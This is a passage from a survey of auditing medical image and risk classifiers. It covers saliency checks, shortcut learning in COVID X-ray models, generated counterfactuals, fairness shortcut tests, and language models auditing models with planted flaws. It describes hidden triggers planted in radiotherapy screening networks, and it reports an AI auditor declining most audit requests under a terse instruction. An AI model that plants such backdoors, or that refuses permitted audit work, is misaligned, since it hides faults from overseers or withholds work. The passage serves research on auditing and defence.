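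*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much these tests prove and reports that the results depend on the images and the task. When the researchers put several objects in each picture and let only one determine the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave clearly different maps for a network with random weights. Researchers still use the original weight test on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

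An auditor usually wants to know whether a map would reveal a fault nobody suspects. To find out, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built faulty models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. In others, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class paired with that signal, and as normal if no signal switched more than 10%.

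The researchers compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity scale on which identical images score 1. For the faulty hand X-ray model, four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on tagged images, so an auditor who already suspected the tag could have confirmed it. But maps from the normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an auditor could have wrongly concluded that this model relied on the tag too. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

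An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may not have any images that contain it. The researchers compared the faulty and normal models' maps for untagged images and concluded that the maps gave no usable warning. This evidence is harder to interpret because three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar between the two models, so something had changed. However, an auditor normally has no fault-free copy of the model to compare against.

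The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Without a warning about possible spurious signals, people gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they also saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. With a warning, only one method lowered the median to 2, and that method requires the user to supply examples of the suspected feature. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown signals after all.

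Adebayo and colleagues decided which models were faulty by adding the signal to images and rerunning the model. An auditor who suspects a model relies on a particular feature can run the same test without a saliency map.

### The COVID-19 classifiers that learned the wrong thing

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model from the same kinds of data. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the next year (University of Washington Allen School, 2021).

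Their first dataset had 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, which volunteers had collected from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single US hospital. Because the positive and negative images came from separate sources, a network could label all of them correctly by recognising the source, without learning anything about the disease.

The model did very well on held-out images from these two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained models on the Spanish data, where positive and negative images came from the same region, and found a similar drop when they tested these models on the first dataset. They ruled out some other explanations. Simpler networks did no better on outside data, and the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only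 if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

Saliency maps, which suggested what the models were using, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that radiographers place on an image to mark left and right, arrows left over from journal figures, and the image's edges. The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. A GAN trains a generator to create images and a discriminator to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The GAN changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19, but it also added and removed the letters.

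The GAN had learned how the two sets of images differed, but the classifier didn't necessarily use all of those differences. Its predictions changed for the transformed images, so the GAN must have altered something the classifier used, but it had altered many things at once. To isolate one of them, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

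The swap is stronger evidence than the saliency map or the GAN because it changes one known thing and has a control for the damage that pasting in any patch might do. But the published figures are for individual images, so they don't show how often a marker would reverse a diagnosis.

Testing at a second hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Hospitals often X-ray very sick patients in bed, from the front, and others standing up, from behind. If this holds at both hospitals, a model that relies on the view will look accurate at both. The researchers showed that networks could recognise the view, and the patient's sex, equally well in outside data. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is a reasonable inference, since half the performance disappeared in outside data and shortcuts could explain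 some of the rest, but they didn't directly measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative cases, that property is available as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. An auditor can run this check without access to the model, but it can't show that a particular model relies on the shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning isn't limited to COVID-19 or to one network design, and that adding data doesn't necessarily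 fix it.

### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

Auditors can cut and paste a letter in the corner of an X-ray, but not the texture of a mole. A saliency map that highlights the mole can't show whether its colour, border or pattern mattered. DeGrave and Lee therefore worked with dermatologists on a method that generates altered photographs. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, used it to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. Nature Biomedical Engineering published the study, according to the Allen School's *More than skin deep*.

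Two of the five classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), were smartphone apps for the public. ModelDerm was an academic model, a later version of which received approval for use in Europe. DeepDerm was a reconstruction of a well-known academic model, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition. The method requires access to a model's weights. Several developers refused to supply theirs, but the researchers extracted the weights of both apps from the installation files. An outsider could not do this with a model that runs only on its owner's servers.

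#### How the paired images were made

For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator to alter a photograph until the classifier gave a chosen score. Training rewarded the generator for meeting three conditions:

- The altered image looks real to a discriminator.
- The classifier gives it a score in the requested range, such as 0.8 to 0.9.
- The generator can approximately recover the original photograph from the altered one, which discourages it from drawing a different mole.

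In an earlier version of the technique, the discriminator compared altered images with real images that the classifier had given the same score. This pushed the generator to copy anything typical of high-scoring images, including features the classifier didn't use. The researchers changed the discriminator to compare altered images with all real images, whatever their score. This greatly reduced the pressure on the generator to make changes that didn't affect the score.

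The researchers produced two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. They compared these with each other instead of with the original, so that a side effect of the generator, such as a slight blur, would appear in both versions and not be mistaken for a finding. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and type of photograph. The photographs were either ordinary clinical pictures or close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of skin. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor.

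#### What the dermatologists saw

Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible defects. They then examined pairs based on 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermatoscope images, without knowing which classifier was involved or which image it had called malignant. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. For the remaining pairs, they chose from a menu that the researchers had made by grouping those descriptions, and they could still add new terms. The table lists some of the most common differences.

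| Difference between the two versions | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the mole | Usually more malignant | Recognised sign |
| Irregular pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
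| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermatoscope images | May indicate where on the body the mole is |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in clinical images | Could be lighting, camera settings or skin tone |

All five classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use. ModelDerm's odd result for darker moles came from dermatoscope images, a type not in its training data. Scanoma's outputs matched the dermatologists' judgments of which version looked malignant most often, even though some others were more accurate. None of the five did well on the only test set certain not to overlap with their training data, so a classifier can respond to the features doctors expect and still be a poor diagnostic tool.

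#### Checking the findings

The researchers could check one finding separately because software can change an image's colour precisely. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and recorded each classifier's response. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. A change in lighting could therefore shift the two products' scores for the same mole in opposite directions.

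The colour test also showed that how often dermatologists noticed a feature is a poor guide to how much it affects a model's output. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in up to 42% of pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose output fell by 0.17. How often a feature is noted depends on how many photographs it is relevant to, how readily the generator changes it and how easily people notice it.

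No tool can reliably alter most of the other features with the same precision, such as by adding an irregular pigment network and changing nothing else, so the evidence for those features depends on the generator. If the malignant version of a photograph has a darker mole and less hair, the classifier responded to the combination. The redesigned training makes it likely that both changes mattered, but features could also change together because the image has to look real. For example, a realistic picture in pinker light has both a pinker mole and pinker skin. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge this problem with darker surrounding skin, where they couldn't separate skin tone from lighting.

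The dermatologists could also report only what they noticed and could describe. They would not have listed a faint compression pattern in the image file, for example, even if a classifier responded to it. The screening may have narrowed the results further, because the researchers kept a photograph only if its altered versions passed the screening for all five classifiers. The audit gives good evidence that the listed features influence the classifiers, but a feature's absence from the list is not evidence that a classifier ignores it.

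### StylEx and the status of a hypothesis

A group at Google developed a similar workflow that tries to change one feature at a time. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied it to eight prediction tasks using chest X-rays and two kinds of eye photograph. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier, or take an existing one, and check that it is accurate enough to be worth explaining.
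2. Train an image generator called StylEx, which must reproduce each image closely enough for the classifier to give it the same score.
3. Adjust the generator's internal settings one at a time, and keep those that most often change the classifier's score by more than 0.15.
4. Show the resulting images to a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers, who describe each change and suggest why it might help the classifier.

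In the dermatology audit, the generator could change anything that affected the model's score, and the dermatologists had to separate the changes by eye. StylEx separates them before anyone reviews the images, so reviewers are less likely to miss a subtle change because of a striking one. But the generator's settings may not match medical concepts, and one setting could still control two features that usually occur together.

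Some tasks served as checks because doctors already knew which visual signs to expect. For cataracts, StylEx produced the spoke-like streaks that ophthalmologists look for. It also showed that thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the same change raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was female, so the panel suspected that make-up was a proxy for sex. In chest X-rays, image exposure affected the classifier's prediction of an abnormality, possibly because portable machines produce more variable images and hospitals use them on sicker patients.

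The researchers present their results as hypotheses and warn that the method doesn't establish causes. But when a generated image with thicker eyeliner gets a higher score, the edit did cause the classifier's output to change. It is unclear whether the edit changed only the eyeliner, and why eyeliner and haemoglobin are related in the data.

The panel's explanations can be speculative, as with one finding about diabetes. A pale ring around the cornea, which becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar, although older people tend to have higher blood sugar. The panel suggested that the photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. This is plausible, but testing it would require the programme's referral records.

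Sometimes the experts could see a change but couldn't describe it. Lang and colleagues also warn that StylEx struggles with images whose background and camera angle vary, such as ordinary photographs of skin, and that it may not reliably explain the result for an individual patient. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024), a later account of the work for Google, describes a scale for sorting the panel's conclusions, from known associations to those with a strong likelihood of bias. A hospital could use the scale to decide which findings to investigate first.

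### How clean is a generated change?

Newer studies try to control what the generator changes, and some measure how well this works. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator called RadCF that takes separate instructions for the X-ray view, the patient's age and sex, and effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. An auditor can ask it to change the view and keep everything else the same. The researchers used separate classifiers to check whether the edited images followed the instructions.

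When images were edited with an instruction to change only the view, the checking classifiers found the new view in 99.6% of them and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. A rival method preserved effusion status slightly better, at 76.2%. Some of these apparent failures must be the checking classifier's mistakes, since it would misread some real X-rays too. Even so, if an auditor changes the view and an effusion detector's score rises, the auditor can't conclude that the detector relies on the view, because the edit may also have added something that looks like fluid.

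Xing and colleagues report that their generated images can be used to detect and reduce shortcut learning in a classifier. An auditor could make such a result more convincing by repeating it with a different image generator, or by checking it against real pairs of X-rays taken of the same patient on the same day, one from each view.

Editing by text instruction has a related problem. *RoentMod* (2025), which introduces another tool for editing chest X-rays, reports that earlier text-guided methods added things nobody had asked for, and that radiologists had not evaluated the synthetic images. Unrequested changes are especially hard to catch in medicine, because an engineer may not recognise a small fracture the generator has added.

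*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) builds the altered image without a separate generator, from regions that the classifier's own explanations identify as causes of its output. It presents the result as an audit of that model, not a simulation of disease. This removes one source of error, the generator's tendency to change features together. The altered images are probably less realistic, though, and a doctor may find it harder to say what an unrealistic change represents.

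### Testing whether unfairness depends on an attribute

A diagnosis should not depend on eyeliner or hospital tags, so any reliance on them is a fault. Age can be relevant, because many diseases are more common in older people. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore count an effect of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate.

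Researchers tested how much information about age was contained in a network that detects effusion in chest X-rays. They froze its internal layers and trained a simple predictor to estimate patients' ages from them. The estimates were wrong by an average of 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone. The effusion network therefore contained some information about age, even though it hadn't been trained to predict it. Its error rates also varied with age, but neither finding shows that the information about age caused the uneven errors.

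To test this, the researchers varied how much information about age the network encoded and observed how fairness changed. They gave the network a second output that predicted age. During training, each output's errors produce corrections to the layers that both outputs share. Multiplying the age output's corrections by a positive number makes the shared layers encode more information about age, and multiplying them by a negative number removes that information. The researchers used 25 multipliers and trained five networks with each, for 125 in all.

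They measured unfairness by how steeply the true and false positive rates changed with age. If the average slope is s, performance changes by a factor of about e^(10s) over a decade of life, so a slope of 0.02 means a change of about 22%. If networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode less about age should be fairer, so larger errors in predicting age should go with less unfairness.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
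|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age gap deliberately widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The method worked as it should on the effusion data. The correlation was strong where the researchers had created a shortcut and absent where they had removed it. They also compared networks from which age could be predicted equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in networks trained on data with the widened gap. An auditor who finds that a network encodes age therefore knows very little about whether it treats older and younger patients differently.

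The acne model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no clear sign of a shortcut. They suggest the lower sensitivity could have other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or too few older patients in the data. The acne model's correlation of −0.18 was not significant, but it is close to the significant −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, so the evidence for a difference between the two is weaker than those labels imply. Their method also doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does.

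Shortcut testing is hard for an outside auditor mainly because it requires retraining. The auditor would need the training images, the diagnoses, the patients' ages, the training code and enough computing power for 125 runs. A hospital that has bought a finished product normally has none of these, and even the vendor may no longer have the original data. The result also describes the training process, not the network the hospital installed. A hospital could reasonably ask the vendor to run the test before a sale. After the sale, a hospital with black-box access can still alter real images by hand, as with the left-right markers, and look for uneven error rates, but it can't vary how much the network encodes about age.

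A vendor that won't share its model's weights might agree to export embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses internally to summarise each image. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) assembled more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts and tested 13 that need only embeddings, labels and patient characteristics. Three of the 13 gave a false alarm every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. The false alarms disappeared when at least seven of the 12 methods suited to the artificial data had to agree.

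This rule may be too strict for real scans. On one of two chest X-ray collections, at most six of the 13 methods detected any of the three characteristics tested in any of the four networks. After Cajas and colleagues excluded the three unreliable methods, at most three of the remaining ten did. Most of these methods also show only what information the embeddings contain, not whether the network uses it.

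## Testing audit methods with planted flaws

Cajas and colleagues made their own test data and left shortcuts out of it, so when three of their shortcut-finding methods reported shortcuts, they knew these were false alarms. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real hospital or lending model, so an audit method may miss some faults or report ones that don't exist without the auditor knowing.

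Researchers can test an audit method by planting a known defect in a working model, mixing the altered model with unaltered ones, and having the auditor examine them all without knowing which is which. The unaltered models matter as much as the altered ones, because a method that calls every model faulty will flag every planted flaw. The test justifies trust in the method only for defects like those it found, and only if it did not flag the unaltered models.

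In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo (2020) planted several kinds of bug in image classifiers to test explanation methods. The methods could reveal that a classifier relied on an image's background, but could not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples. People shown the explanations failed to spot the defective models and mostly judged them by their predictions. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of models with verified bugs, so that researchers could compare methods on the same faults. Researchers now plant flaws in language models too, including the 56 models in *AuditBench* (2026) and the clinical models in *How to train your model organism* (2026).

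The planted flaw may not be the model's only one. As *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) points out, nobody can calculate an auditor's rate of false discoveries without knowing all of the model's flaws. If an auditor reports a flaw that the researchers did not plant, the researchers have to check whether the model has it.

### Thirty-two models of stroke outcome

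Liu and Yang ran such a test on models trained with real patients' records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries in the 1990s. The trial recorded 25 clinical facts about each person, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Liu and Yang trained the models on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995 and kept the later patients for testing.

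They trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted decision trees, and an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model that can also include terms for some pairs of inputs. For each kind, they trained one model to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months. The eight models were almost equally accurate, with AUROCs between 0.789 and 0.794. They then made three flawed copies of each model, which gave them 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

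Each flawed copy had one defect, which a program drew at random and added to the model's log-odds:

- Subgroup: the model's output is 1.0 too low for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women with a certain symptom.
- Reversal: an established risk factor works backwards. If drowsiness raised the log-odds by 0.8 in the clean model, it lowers them by 0.8 in the flawed copy.
- Step: the output jumps up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary point, such as age 69.

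The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write and run code, but the code could only send patients' records to the audited model and receive log-odds in return. The prompt asked for problems of these three kinds but did not mention planted flaws. Astra also had to write a surrogate model and list any relationships that a doctor would not expect. It audited each model three times, in separate sessions with a median length of 16 minutes.

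The researchers fixed the scoring rules before the first audit, and a program applied them. The researchers also checked the code Astra ran and found no attempt in the query-only audits to look inside the tool that added the flaws.

### One planted flaw, from query to verdict

In the neural network that predicts death, the program lowered the predicted log-odds by 1.0 for women with hemianopia, the loss of half the field of vision. These women made up 8% of the training patients. A woman whose predicted risk should have been 40% would get a prediction of 20%.

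An auditor can expose this flaw with four queries about one patient, changing only sex and hemianopia. The figures below are invented, except for the planted shift.

| Patient | Log-odds without the flaw | Log-odds with the flaw | Predicted risk with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, no hemianopia | −1.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Man, hemianopia | −1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Woman, no hemianopia | −1.4 | −1.4 | 20% |
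| Woman, hemianopia | −0.9 | −1.9 | 13% |

Hemianopia raises the log-odds by 0.5 for the man and lowers them by 0.5 for the woman. The difference between these two effects is −1.0, the size of the planted flaw. An auditor who measured only the average effect of hemianopia would find nothing if half the patients were women, because the two effects would cancel out.

The auditor doesn't know which pair of inputs to test, but there are few enough to test them all. The stroke models have 21 yes-or-no inputs, which form 210 pairs. Starting from a patient with all 21 set to "no", the auditor needs 232 records: the starting record, 21 with one input changed and 210 with two. A real network may contain interactions of its own, so the auditor would repeat the test on other patients to see whether the gap persists.

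Liu and Yang measure the shift across all patients by fitting an additive model to the audited model's log-odds and then adding a term for the suspected subgroup. The term's coefficient measures how far the subgroup departs from what its members' other characteristics imply. They had planned to use the additive model's average error in the subgroup, but this understated the planted shifts. For example, suppose the planted shift is −1 for women with hemianopia, half the patients are women, and half of each sex have hemianopia. The additive model absorbs three-quarters of the shift by lowering its estimates for all women and for everyone with hemianopia, so its average error in the subgroup is only −0.25.

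The scoring program counted a planted subgroup as found if Astra reported a shift of −0.5 or lower for a group whose Jaccard index with the planted one was at least 0.5. The Jaccard index is the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either. Suppose the planted subgroup has 1,000 patients. A report naming 700 of them and nobody else scores 0.70 and counts. A report naming all 2,100 patients with hemianopia includes the whole subgroup but scores only 0.48, so it doesn't count. An auditor could therefore pass by locating the subgroup roughly, even if the report left out half of the affected patients.

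Astra found this flaw in all three of its audits of the network.

### What the auditor found and what it missed

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. Its three audits of each model always gave the same result, so the 72 audits count as 24 independent results. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is therefore 80% to 99%.

| Planted flaw | Audits by Astra that found it | Models in which the script found it |
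|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversal | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

Astra's three misses were all of the same flaw, the reversed effect of visuospatial disorder in the logistic regression for death. In the clean model, this disorder raised the log-odds of death by an average of 0.29, the smallest effect among the reversed factors. The others had effects of 0.44 or more.

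The last column shows the results for a script written to search for the same three kinds of flaw through queries. The script found all 24. The people who wrote it knew which flaws they had planted and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to design its own search and supply its own medical knowledge. Still, a hospital that knows which flaws it is worried about can probably test for them with a short script instead of a language model.

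### Why 60% of the reports failed, and how many were wrong

Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of its 1,132 reports, 1,089 could be checked against the audited model, and 655 of these (60%) failed the check. This 60% is not the share of reports that Astra made up.

A reported step or subgroup passed only if it shifted the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a reported reversal passed only if it held on average. A report could fail because the effect it described was real but too small. For example, a step of 0.15, which raises a 20% risk to about 22.5%, falls short of the threshold. A report could also fail because it was true of only some patients. In a hospital with slightly more men than women, "hemianopia lowers the predicted risk" would fail the check for the flawed network above, although it is true of every woman in the example.

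After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failed reports by what the model actually did.

| Kind of problem | Reports checked | Passed | Present but too small | True of some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversal | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

The 164 reports not found in the model are 15% of those checked. Most of the other failures were small steps in the two kinds of model built from decision trees, whose outputs change in steps by design. The median size of these steps was 0.15, and one in eight was below 0.05. The researchers set no minimum size for this group, so a step counted as "present" isn't necessarily clinically important.

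Overall, 15% of the reported findings were not in the model, but the rate varied widely by type: 9% for steps, 33% for subgroups and 55% for reversals. At least 21 of the 22 reversals that passed were planted, so at most one of the 92 or so others that Astra reported passed. A hospital that received such an audit should be much more sceptical of "this risk factor works backwards" than of "the risk jumps at this age".

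Audits of clean models give the best measure of false alarms. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models, and listed more problems for them (17.3 on average) than for flawed ones (10.0). When it found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 audits. But its lists for clean models also had a first item, which passed the check in 6 audits and was not in the model at all in 11.

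How useful a warning is depends on how common serious flaws are. Suppose one in ten models sent for audit has a flaw like the planted ones. If the hospital treats any reported problem as a warning, nearly every audit produces one, and a warning raises the chance that the model is flawed from 10% to only about 11%. If the hospital instead checks the first problem on the list with its own queries and ignores it if it fails the check, a warning raises the chance to about 30%. The 30% figure is based on only eight clean models, and "clean" means only that the researchers planted no flaws in them, so some of the problems that passed the check may deserve correction. The check is easy to run because it needs no patient outcomes and can be automated.

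### What a faithful surrogate can hide

Astra's surrogates reproduced the audited models closely, accounting on average for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds (a mean R² of 0.976). The neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with a mean R² of 0.941. For comparison, the researchers fitted a simpler 42-term surrogate to each model, and these had a mean R² of 0.959. Astra's surrogates were longer, with a median of 128 terms, about 25 of which multiplied two inputs together. A program can test a formula of that length, but a clinician could not understand it at a glance.

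*Distill-and-Compare* (2017) fitted surrogates, which are readable models, to the outputs of four risk-scoring systems, partly because companies often restrict queries to their products. A high R² is weak evidence that a surrogate has captured a flaw, though, because R² measures average fit across all patients. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 2, and a planted flaw lowers them by 1.0 for 8% of patients. A surrogate that leaves out the flaw but is otherwise perfect would have a mean squared error of about 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.07, and therefore an R² of about 0.96.

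In the stroke study, one of the planted subgroups in the logistic regressions was patients over 65 with both hemianopia and dysphasia (difficulty with language). The 42-term surrogate has no term for this subgroup, but it still scored at least 0.968 on every logistic regression, including the flawed copies.

Errors can also concentrate in the cases that someone wants explained. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted local surrogates around 50 points where a small network was nearly undecided. The average squared gap between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.109 near those points and 0.054 over the whole region sampled. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, compared surrogates' fidelity across groups of people in four datasets, including one of deaths in intensive care. Fidelity for disadvantaged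 groups was as much as 21% lower than the average. An auditor who reports one R² for everyone should therefore also report it for each group the audit is meant to protect.

A surrogate that closely matches a model can still be much worse than the model at predicting real outcomes. In an example from *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in a network's predictions of medical insurance costs. It accounted for only 67% of the variation in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model fitted directly to the data. The surrogate had missed what made the network more accurate than a simple model.

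### Unexpected relationships

Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean stroke models that were not established risk factors. Liu and Yang tested each one on the patients who joined the trial later, adjusting for the other inputs. They counted a relationship as holding if the effect had the stated direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Only 68 (11%) held, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs with random directions.

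A faithful reading of a model includes any noise the model learned, so most of these relationships may be real features of the models but not hold among patients. Some could hold among patients but be too weak to detect in a sample of about 7,600. The 11% may slightly overstate Astra's success, because a few of the hundreds of tests will succeed by luck. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns of the same problem when a program searches small groups of people for high error rates. Querying the model avoids this problem because the same version always returns the same score for the same record.

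An ordinary regression scan of the training data produced a shorter list of 101 relationships, 28% of which held in later patients. This comparison favoured the scan, because its list contained only its strongest candidates. When the researchers kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, 33% of Astra's and 30% of the scan's held in later patients. Astra had 19 distinct relationships that held, and the scan had also found 16 of them. So far, there is little sign that asking a language model to read a clinical model is a better way to make medical discoveries than analysing the data.

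### Whether it helps to see the weights

In early November 2026, MIT researchers reported that Astra could raise a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing about 0.016% of its weights (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). If language models could read weights directly, auditors would have a strong reason to demand the weights from vendors. But the demonstrations did not separate the ability to read raw numbers from the ability to run code to analyse them.

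Liu and Yang (2026) separated the two in *Computation, not weight access*, a study completed before the stroke audits. They trained neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when a laboratory value exceeds 6. Astra had to write a surrogate for each network. A relationship counted as recovered if it appeared in the surrogate with the right sign and at least half its true strength.

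| Weights in the network | Recovered from the printed weights, without tools | Recovered with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| 2,817 | not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 3,457 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | not tested | 12 of 12 |

Without tools, Astra was unreliable on a network with 3,457 weights. Repeated runs of the same task could give very different answers, with one relationship reported as anywhere from absent to more than twice its true strength. Scoring one patient takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so scoring 100 patients takes about 350,000. Astra wrote in its replies that it couldn't do this arithmetic, and instead used the slopes around one typical patient, whose laboratory values were all 5. Those slopes were correct, but a slope measured at 5 shows little about a risk that starts to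 rise at 6.

With a calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks that had no such relationship. It did equally well whether the calculator held the weights or returned only predictions. On the two stroke networks that Astra audited both ways, the mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. A vendor can therefore keep its weights secret in this kind of audit if it allows enough queries. Goyal and colleagues found much the same for measuring gaps between groups.

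One network in the simulation had a more realistic fault, in which its training labels left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network's log-odds for these women were 1.60 lower than those of a network trained on complete records. With a calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs and placed the age boundary correctly. It raised one false alarm in six runs on the unbiased network. A script that searched every combination of up to three yes-or-no conditions, with an optional age limit, found the group in under a second but put the boundary at 70. Neither Astra nor the script could have learned from queries that deaths were missing, because the network would give the same outputs if these women really did survive more often.

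The wording of the instructions also affected the results. With a one-sentence system instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, on the grounds that a group's risk can't be "too low" without a stated point of comparison. This is correct, and lenders face the same problem when they choose a reference population. With a longer instruction to choose a sensible reference and name it, Astra declined none of 24 requests. An audit report should therefore include the instructions given to the language model, and nobody should treat a refusal as a finding of no flaws.

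### Radiotherapy networks and the problem of clearing a healthy model

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tested weight reading on networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network takes eight numbers, such as dose limits for the jawbone and spinal cord, and decides whether a request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. A written four-rule protocol gives the right answer for every request.

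The researchers planted most flaws through the training data. In some networks, for instance, every training request with an impossible jawbone limit also broke another rule, so the network learned to ignore the jawbone. In others, the spinal cord limit was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. A third kind had a hidden trigger, which sent a request with a missing body structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The auditor, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5, received the protocol and the printed weights but no tools.

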